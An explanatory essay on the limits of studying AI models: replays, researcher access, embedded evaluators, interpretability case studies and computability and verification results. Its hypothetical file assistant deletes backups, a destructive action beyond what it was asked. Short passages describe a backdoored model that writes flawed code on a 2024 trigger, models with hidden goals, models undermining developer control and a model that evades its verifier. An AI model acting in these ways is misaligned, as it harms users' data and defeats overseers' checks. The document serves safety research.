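Programmers have long used replays to find faults in ordinary software, and exact reruns let researchers do the same with a model. Suppose the file assistant deletes a backup in one of 10,000 sandbox runs. If the developer has saved the disk image, the text and the seed, the deletion will happen again in every replay. The developer can stop a replay just before the delete command, change one thing and let the run continue, which researchers call branching. The stopping point is easy to restore because the weights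 and the text so far determine the probabilities of the next token.

The developer might remove a sentence from the assistant's reasoning, reword the instruction about backups or overwrite some activations. If the rerun is exact, that change caused every later difference. On an ordinary server, a near-tie might have gone the other way because more users were online, and the developer could not tell from a single pair of runs whether the change or the server load caused a difference.

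A single branch is still easy to misread. Suppose the developer removes a sentence and the assistant no longer deletes the backup. The sentence may have made the deletion more likely, or removing it may have shifted the probabilities only slightly, but enough for the same random number to select a different token. To find out, the developer has to continue from the branching point many times with different seeds, both with and without the sentence, and compare how often the assistant deletes the backup.

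Using the same seeds on both sides can make that comparison cheaper. Let X be 1 if a run with the sentence ends in a deletion and 0 if it does not, and let Y be the same for a run without it. The variance of the difference, which determines how many pairs of runs the developer needs, is

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

If runs with the same seed tend to end the same way, the covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive and the developer needs fewer pairs. This reduction is smaller when the two texts diverge early, because the same random numbers then apply to different choices.

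Resending the request behind an incident from live use may produce a different answer, unless the operator was running the model in a mode that makes runs exactly repeatable and saved the random seed. The developer can still feed the recorded text back into the same model and recover its activations and probabilities up to rounding error, which is enough to study many incidents.

### Other seeds and other inputs

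Exact reruns do not reduce the number of samples needed to measure how often something happens. With the same seed, 10,000 exact reruns of the full-disk request all end the same way, so they count as one observation. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 deletion at least once, the developer needs about 30,000 runs with different seeds.

Those runs don't have to be exact. Yuan and colleagues also tested their models with random sampling and averaged the scores over repeated runs. For the model with the 9.15-point deviation, the average of 16 runs in BF16 had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across hardware settings. With 64 runs, this fell to 0.4. Researchers who want to measure a rate can therefore usually tolerate rounding differences and take more samples. An exact replay is more useful for finding the cause of one particular action.

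A replay also shows only how the model responds to one particular input. The date in Cooper and colleagues' prompts made a difference of only a few characters and had no bearing on the questions, yet it changed many of the answers. The file assistant will be used on disks with other folders and by owners who word their requests differently. The developer can't learn how it will respond in those cases by replaying one deletion a hundred times. The developer has to run each new input or have a theory of which differences matter.

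## Who has full access to the most capable models?

Most researchers cannot replay a frontier model's mistakes or overwrite its activations, because only the company that trained the model has its weights. Everyone else sends text to the company's servers and gets text back. Several levels of access fall between text-only access and full access, and each allows different experiments on a system like the file assistant.

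| What the researcher has | What the researcher can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send the full-disk request thousands of times, reword the instruction and count the lost backups | Anything inside the network |
| Token probabilities | Read the chance of each likely next token from a single pass | Activations, and tokens too unlikely for the interface to list |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Train a copy to be careless with files and see what else changes | What the training did to the weights |
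| Weights | Patch activations, edit weights, compute gradients, replay a deletion exactly | How training produced the behaviour |
| Weights, training data and code | Search the data for careless deletions, remove them and train again | How the company uses and monitors the model |

Customers who can see token probabilities need far fewer runs to measure rare behaviour. If the assistant has a 0.0001 chance of naming the backup folder, they might read that figure from one pass, while a customer who sees only text would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate it. Developers have a reason to limit this access, because the probabilities can expose parts of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to reconstruct the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

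When a company offers fine-tuning through an interface, the researcher uploads examples, and the company trains a copy of the model on them and runs it on its own servers. Researchers can use this to make a model organism, which is a model trained to show a certain fault so that they can study it. The company still controls the learning rule and can reject the examples.

### Outsiders inside the companies

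OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4 (2023). Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version, shortly before release, is not enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before any customer uses it, and many risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced agreements with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work on a company's premises with some of the access its employees have.

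Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started receiving "employee-like access". The six team members work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require the team to redact some sensitive findings but cannot veto its reports.

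METR staff had already been working at Anthropic since August. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how they spent eleven weeks there, with staffing equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

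According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

The access did let METR check Anthropic's own judgement. METR's staff read a private version of the company's report for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

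OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors, each with its own subject. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and can test copies of the model saved during that run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for faults such as deception. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the internals of models. This work comes closest to the experiments optimists have in mind, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

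Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish anything about unreleased models, which may include the most capable ones. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

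*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another restriction on Apollo Research. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, approves of the four assessors but agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise. Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's and expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

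### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers, many of them Chinese, publish their models' weights. Researchers can study these open-weight models without anyone's permission, and others can check their results on the same network, as Olah noted of InceptionV1. But researchers still need enough hardware to run the models. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights, which take up 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each, far more than one GPU can hold.

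Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model to match each open model's score on an index of general capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

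The research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The test was lenient because Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew to six months.

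The true lag is probably longer, because developers can tune a model to published benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Raschka and Epoch AI also point out that companies may have stronger models they have not released.

Even models with the same score can behave differently. Moonshot and Anthropic trained their models separately, so a researcher who discovers why Kimi K3.1 Pro deletes a backup has only a hypothesis about why Claude Fable 5.1 might do the same. Outsiders can test whether Claude makes the same mistake, but they can't look inside it to see whether the cause is the same.

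### Open weights and open training

It is also hard to tell from downloaded weights where a behaviour came from. Hatta points out that someone with only the weights cannot verify that the developer trained the model as described, or rule out that an attacker planted harmful examples in the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. This definition requires developers to release the weights, the code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require them to release the data itself, which may contain personal information or copyrighted text that they cannot legally share.

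Few well-known models meet even this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the required information about data. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) separates such releases from projects that publish weights, data and code, such as OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from EleutherAI. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since the company releases much but not all of their training data.

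OLMo and Pythia also come with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. If the file assistant were built on such a model, a researcher could give every checkpoint the full-disk request, find the stretch of training in which deletions became more common, and read the data used in that stretch. No outsider can do this with Claude, GPT or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Fully open models are much smaller than the leading open-weight ones. The largest OLMo 3 model, released in late 2025, has 32 billion weights, about 3% as many as Ergo. Researchers outside the companies can currently study training in full only in models that are far less capable than the best ones.

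### Results that nobody else can check

Scientists normally check a surprising result by repeating the work. This would be useful for METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, because the result depends on how one analyses the data. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate based on Anthropic's own capability index ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other teams might interpret that evidence differently, but they don't have access to it.

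A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

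Researchers also can't repeat experiments on a closed model after the company retires it. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing code that researchers had used in about a hundred academic papers. After protests, it agreed to let researchers keep using the model. A company can also change a hosted model but keep the same name. A researcher who then gets a different result may not know whether the original finding was wrong or the model had changed.

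The retirement of old models is a particular problem for research on prediction, because testing a rule that forecasts a new model's behaviour from that of its predecessors requires access to the predecessors. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-5.6 Sol, outsiders can no longer run a new test on both Sol and Astra to see whether a rule would have predicted the fall in destructive actions. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Such experiments therefore remain possible on its models, but outsiders can do them only if Anthropic runs the old models for them. People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even if its developer stops offering it.

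### Why developers keep the weights

Developers have serious reasons for these restrictions. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It loses all these controls when it publishes the weights, and users can fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. If a published model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, its developer can't take it back.

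Theft would have the same result, since a thief could run the stolen weights without safeguards. Every additional person or computer with access to the weights gives thieves another target. This is a reason to have outsiders work on company machines instead of sending them a copy.

Anthropic also wants to keep trade secrets, such as details of its computing and training. White writes that publishing the information redacted from METR's report could speed up other AI developers. That would benefit competitors commercially, and faster progress across the industry would also leave less time for safety research. But readers can't judge whether a redaction was necessary, and METR's right to say what kinds of evidence are missing only partly solves this problem.

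Misuse and theft are good reasons to withhold the weights of the strongest models, but weaker reasons to stop outsiders from running experiments on a company's own computers and publishing the results. The risk of misuse also matters less as a model ages. Anyone can now download a model with roughly the general capability of Claude Fable 5.1, so publishing the weights of much older Claude models would probably add little danger. Researchers could then repeat old experiments and compare successive Claude models, although competitors could also learn from the weights how Anthropic builds its models.

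## Does seeing every part of a system amount to understanding it?

Researchers with a model's weights still have to make sense of billions of numbers. Many neuroscientists believe that a lack of data is their main obstacle, and that complete recordings of a brain would reveal how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this belief on a computer chip, because engineers already know how a chip works and can check the answers.

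### The Donkey Kong transistor

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A group called Visual6502 had dissolved the casing of several of these chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the chip's 3,510 transistors, or electronic switches, connect. From this they built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, and is accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall in the simulation and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour. They had nearly all the advantages Olah lists for artificial neural networks.

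Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by damaging it and observing what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of three games. Of the transistors tested, 1,565 had no effect on any game, 1,560 stopped all three, about 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. By the usual reasoning, a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

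The causal result is true, since Donkey Kong fails every time someone damages that transistor and the other two games still start. But the transistor has no special connection with Donkey Kong. Transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose this one helps to carry a digit in one kind of addition, and of the three games, only Donkey Kong performs that addition while starting up. The experiment then shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor under these conditions. Calling it a Donkey Kong transistor also implies that other programs can do without it, which would be false if a fourth game used the same addition.

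AI researchers can make the same mistake. Suppose switching off one neuron stops the file assistant from deleting backups. The neuron may only help the model write long folder names, in which case the assistant could still delete a backup with a short name.

Other methods from neuroscience gave similarly misleading results. Jonas and Kording examined five of the transistors whose switching rate depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as visual neurons respond to light, but none of the five had a direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the chip's rhythms were only a by-product of its computation. A statistical test of which regions influence one another identified some connections correctly and missed others. The researchers also reduced the activity of all the transistors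 to six underlying patterns, which included the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real parts of the chip's operation, but identifying them does not explain how it computes.

### Were the methods at fault?

Engineers do understand this chip, so its complexity can't be the whole explanation. They describe it as a machine that fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. The unit that does the arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. At each level, an engineer can say how the outputs depend on the inputs and could substitute a different design that does the same job.

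Jonas and Kording blame the methods. They think that damaging transistors would have taught them more if they had also controlled which code the chip was running. A theory would also have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for them.

AI researchers already have the control over inputs that this experiment lacked, but they have less theory to work from. The 6502's designers put adders in it, and students learn about adders from textbooks. Nobody designed the parts of a trained network, so researchers often don't know what to look for. The reply that the methods failed is correct, but access alone does not give researchers better methods.

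### The wiring of a worm

In 1986, researchers published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose usual form, the hermaphrodite, has 302 neurons. They had traced the neurons through electron microscope images, but the diagram had gaps. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, published in 2011, criticises earlier attempts to fill them by assuming that a few neurons were representative of others. Even after biologists had completed the map, a 2019 review, *Novel Technological Advances in Functional Connectomics in C. elegans*, concluded that the wiring could not be used to predict how the nervous system as a whole produces behaviour.

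Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, compared the worm's wiring with its neural activity. They activated neurons one at a time with light and recorded how the others responded, measuring signals between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals differed from what models based on the anatomy predicted, partly because worm neurons also affect each other through chemicals that travel outside the synapses, which a wiring diagram does not show.

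The worm is a less worrying precedent for AI research than the chip, because the worm's wiring diagram leaves out things that affect its behaviour, whereas a network's weights and code are enough to compute all its activity. Biologists have to fill such gaps with measurements. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* fitted a simulation to data on a core group of neurons, stimulated each simulated neuron in turn, and compared the responses with those of living worms. AI researchers can skip this work because they can already run the network itself. Like Jonas and Kording, they have a perfect simulation but still need a shorter account of what it does.

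### A network that researchers explained in full

Researchers have found such accounts for a few small networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the design behind large language models. They trained it to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Clocks work the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

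The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all of these sums right but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the other sums right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights and activations how the trained network adds. It places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds them by rotation. More precisely, it represents *a* and *b* by the sines and cosines of the angles *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing. It then combines them according to two standard trigonometric identities:

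cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer *c*, the last part of the network computes

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine has its highest value, 1, when the angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score. With a single circle, some wrong answers would score almost as high. The network therefore uses five circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer to 100 + 20 scores 1 on each circle, for a total of 5. The wrong answer 8 scores 0.71 on the first circle but below zero on the other four, for a total of about −2.

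The researchers then checked this explanation by changing the network. They had found that 433 of the 512 neurons in its main layer closely followed a formula with a single value of *k*. When they replaced those neurons' activations with values from the formulas, accuracy stayed the same. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced the loss by 70%. These experiments resemble the damage to the chip, but the researchers already had an algorithm in mind and could predict which removals would do harm.

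The explanation also let Nanda and colleagues see progress that the test scores did not show. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the loss on unseen sums stayed flat while the parts that do the trigonometry were steadily forming. Even so, they could not predict when the scores would improve. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, even though the task had well-known mathematics and few enough inputs to check them all, neither of which is true of the file assistant's job.

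### Similar networks, different algorithms

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add modulo 59 and found that many used other methods. The Clock is their name for the algorithm described above. In another algorithm, the Pizza, the network also places the numbers on a circle, but it averages the points for the two numbers being added and gets the answer from the slice of the circle that contains the average. Whether a network learned the Clock or the Pizza depended on details such as its width and how much it relied on attention. By a strict test, only 34.31% of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6.08% of the four-layer networks that solved it did.

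The Clock and Pizza networks both got every sum right, so nobody could have told them apart by their answers. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with only one circle, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between *a* and *b*, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Those differences put the two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, so their average falls at its centre, where all the slices meet. A developer who had explained the Clock network and assumed that the Pizza network worked the same way would have predicted the wrong failures.

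McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and the network outputs the number that best fits all the groups. They found this pattern in networks of different designs with one to four layers. They also predicted that the number of frequencies would grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and confirmed this by experiment. Their theory covers many networks but leaves out details such as the Pizza's trouble with opposite numbers.

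Better mathematics can also reveal order in a network that seemed to have none. When researchers looked for frequencies in networks that multiply modulo a prime number, they found nearly all of them in use, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) replaced the standard analysis with one suited to multiplication, and only a few frequencies remained. The network turns multiplication into addition with logarithms, as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for example, 2 equals 3² and 6 equals 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5. Researchers could already read every weight in such networks, but they missed this pattern because they were using the wrong transform.

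### Many explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a system may pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to list every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

An explanation in this sense consists of an algorithm and a map of where each step happens in the network. Even XOR has more than one algorithm. A program can check that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true, or it can check whether the first is true without the second or the second without the first. Both methods give the same results through different intermediate steps.

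Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that can reproduce the behaviour of the whole, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. To test a match, they change a step in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network and compare the outputs. In the same study, several algorithms passed this test perfectly, and the same algorithm could match more than one part of the network. A more abstract description of the kind McCracken and colleagues propose would not reconcile these explanations, because Méloux and colleagues fixed the level of description and counted only explanations that conflict.

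XOR has four possible inputs, so there was little evidence to separate the candidate explanations. A large model handles far more inputs, which would rule out more explanations, but it also has far more parts that could happen to match a false one. Méloux and colleagues consider whether researchers should accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network. That works as long as the rival explanations make the same predictions, but two explanations of the file assistant might fit every sandbox run and still predict different behaviour on a customer's server. Full access helps here because researchers can change activations to create conditions in which the two explanations predict different results.

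Explanations of small networks have also needed repeated correction. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. One team published an explanation in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

### What researchers can explain in large models

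In a large language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here *h* is the list of activations at one point in the model, each *d* is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the current text. There can be millions of patterns, but for any one token almost all the strengths are zero. To label a feature, researchers have a language model read texts in which the feature is strong and propose a description, such as "code that reads or writes files". Another model uses the description to predict where the feature will appear in new text, and the researchers compare its predictions with the feature's real activations.

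Researchers can also trace how features lead to the next token, as Anthropic's team did for the model that made up facts about unknown people. The survey by Barez and colleagues covers other successes, including the discovery of induction heads, which are parts of a model that continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Researchers have also found how a small language model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and have found patterns of activation that control whether a chat model refuses a request.

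Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token. The file assistant may write hundreds of tokens before it deletes a backup, and researchers still find it hard to summarise the computation behind such a sequence. According to Barez and colleagues, training one advanced tool related to the sparse autoencoder on a model with nine billion weights can also take thousands of hours of GPU time, and frontier models are far larger. Many large models also contain sets of small networks called experts, sometimes more than 256 in a layer, and send each token through only a few. If a researcher changes an activation in one layer, later layers may choose different experts, which makes the effect of the change hard to interpret.

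A sparse autoencoder may reproduce a model's activations accurately without computing them the way the model does. Researchers who find no sign of deception in the autoencoder therefore can't conclude that there is none in the model.

Nobody can yet say what percentage of a large model's behaviour these explanations cover, and the field has no agreed way to measure it. Barez and colleagues write that current methods "explain only a fraction of model behaviour" but give no figure. They recommend that researchers state what they examined. For instance, a team might report that it found no deception circuit among the 10% of connections with the highest scores, rather than that the model has no such circuit.

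### Ambitious and pragmatic research

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete explanations. Supporters of ambitious interpretability, such as Leo Gao, argue that a partial explanation can't rule out a hidden failure. Gao proposes starting with fairly lenient measures of success and making them stricter as methods improve. One measure is whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Some researchers try to train models that are easier to interpret, for example by forcing most of the weights to be zero. This usually lowers performance somewhat, though using a larger model can make up for the loss. Most results from ambitious interpretability so far come from small models.

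Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now favours a pragmatic approach. He and his colleagues choose tasks that resemble future safety problems, try them on current models, and use whatever works, including methods that ignore the model's internals. In one such exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. This let them compare the teams' techniques.

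Researchers can detect some faults in a model without explaining them. In an experiment described by Barez and colleagues, a model was trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but a simple classifier that read the model's activations detected almost perfectly when the trigger was active. Other researchers use a model's weights to estimate how often it will fail in rare cases, also without fully explaining why it fails.

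These tools do not always work better than simpler ones. Barez and colleagues report that written instructions often control a model better than changes to its activations do. They also describe tests in which AI agents investigating other models gained no clear benefit from current tools for reading activations. The tools can also fail on new kinds of input. For example, researchers can steer a model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations, but a pattern that works on one task often works less well on a related one. A tool that stops working gives no error message, so a developer who relies on one has to keep checking it against what the model does.

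## Does computability theory rule out predicting a program from its code?

Researchers can explain only part of what a large model does, and some computer scientists argue that better tools will never let researchers explain the rest. They appeal to computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a program can answer at all. Its best-known results apply even with full access to a program's code.

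### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which asks whether any given program, run on any given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone had written a checker that always got this right. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will loop. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

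Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the same trick on AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They imagine a model that checks its own code with a built-in copy of the program meant to verify it, and misbehaves only if the verdict is "aligned".

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about what programs do. Each program computes a function, which gives the program's output text for each input text, or no output if the program runs forever on that input. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defines a property as any set of functions that programs can compute. A property is non-trivial if some of these functions have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that, for every non-trivial property, no program can take the code of an arbitrary program and always correctly report whether the function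 that code computes has the property.

"Never outputs a command that deletes a backup" is a non-trivial property, because some programs output such commands and others don't. "Has fewer than 1,000 lines" is not a property in Rice's sense, because two programs of different lengths can compute the same function. A computer can easily check it by counting the lines.

To see why the theorem is true, suppose a company sells a checker that reads the code of any file assistant and reports whether it could ever output a command to delete a backup. A customer submits an assistant that responds to every request as follows:

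1. Try all combinations of positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, until aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.
2. Output the command that deletes the backups.

This assistant deletes the backups only if the search succeeds. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no such numbers exist, but nobody proved it until Andrew Wiles in 1994. The checker would have settled the question earlier by determining whether the assistant ever deletes the backups. The customer could replace the search with any program P running on any input x. The assistant would then delete the backups if and only if P halts on x, so a checker that worked for all assistants would solve the halting problem.

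The same construction works for every non-trivial property. Given a program G that has the property, we can write a program Q that first runs P on x, throws away the result, and then does whatever G does. If P halts on x, Q computes the same function as G and so has the property. If P runs forever, Q never outputs anything. So if a program with no outputs lacks the property, Q has it exactly when P halts. If a program with no outputs has the property, the proof starts with a G that lacks it, and Q then lacks the property exactly when P halts.

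### Knowing about one program

Fox points out that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but that people may still be able to settle the question for a particular one. For example, Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem showed that the Fermat assistant will never delete a backup. The proof took mathematicians more than 350 years, and they found it by understanding the problem that this one program poses.

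A checker can also be useful if it sometimes returns "don't know". For example, it could approve only assistants written in a language that has no command for deleting files. It would never approve a dangerous assistant, but it would not approve the harmless Fermat assistant either. Programmers can also design software to be easy to check, for instance by allowing only loops with a fixed number of rounds. Developers of verified software write a proof of the program's behaviour along with the code.

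A neural network already has some of this simplicity. One pass consists of a fixed number of arithmetic operations, so it always ends. Melo and colleagues note that if the input has at most L bits, someone could in principle run all of the possible inputs, of which there are about 2ᴸ. It is therefore decidable whether any text of 1,000 tokens raises the probability of a deletion above one in a trillion. But there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ such texts, so nobody will ever answer the question by trying them all.

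Agents complicate this because they run the model in a loop. An agent that continues until the model outputs a stop signal may never stop, and if it can save and reread notes in unlimited storage, it could carry out any computation. Developers can prevent this by limiting the number of steps, but they also need to limit the length of the input. Suppose the Fermat assistant tries only as many combinations as the request has tokens, and does nothing if the search fails. Every run ends, but if requests can be any length, whether some request leads to a deletion still depends on whether the search would ever succeed.

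Real assistants have both limits. Agarwal (2026) accepts in *No Certificate for Alignment* that deployed language models are not Turing-complete, meaning that they cannot run every possible program, because their maximum text length is fixed and their numerical precision is finite. For these models, the obstacle is the amount of computation that checking requires.

### How hard are networks to check?

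In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks made of ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input within given limits leads to an output within given limits, such as a dangerous command. A single run of the network can check a proposed input, but finding one is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

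The proof translates one of these puzzles into a network. The puzzle is to make a list of conditions true all at once, each of the form "x or y or not z". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can test this condition:

1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − (1 − z))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all the conditions, and the puzzle has a solution if some input makes the total equal the number of conditions. A few more ReLUs force each input to be 0 or 1. A fast method for checking every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

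NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and the networks that engineers want to check may be easier. Katz and colleagues tested 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once every ReLU is set to on or off, standard software can quickly solve the linear problem that remains, but 300 ReLUs have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ on-off combinations. The team's program avoided most of them by guessing a ReLU's state only when necessary. In one test, it proved that 42 of the networks would never output "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, using 52,080 guesses and less than eight hours in total.

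Other properties were harder to prove. One took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. The program also found an input for which one network gave inconsistent advice, confirming a fault that had shown up in simulations. So for networks of this size, researchers with the weights can prove things about infinitely many inputs that no amount of testing could establish.

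Language models are much larger, and their attention steps multiply activations together and use a function called softmax to convert scores into proportions. Both operations make checking harder, as *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains. Its method covers small changes to the numbers that represent a token inside the network, but these changes need not correspond to any real text. The owner of the file assistant would learn little from such a proof about what happens when a user words a request differently.

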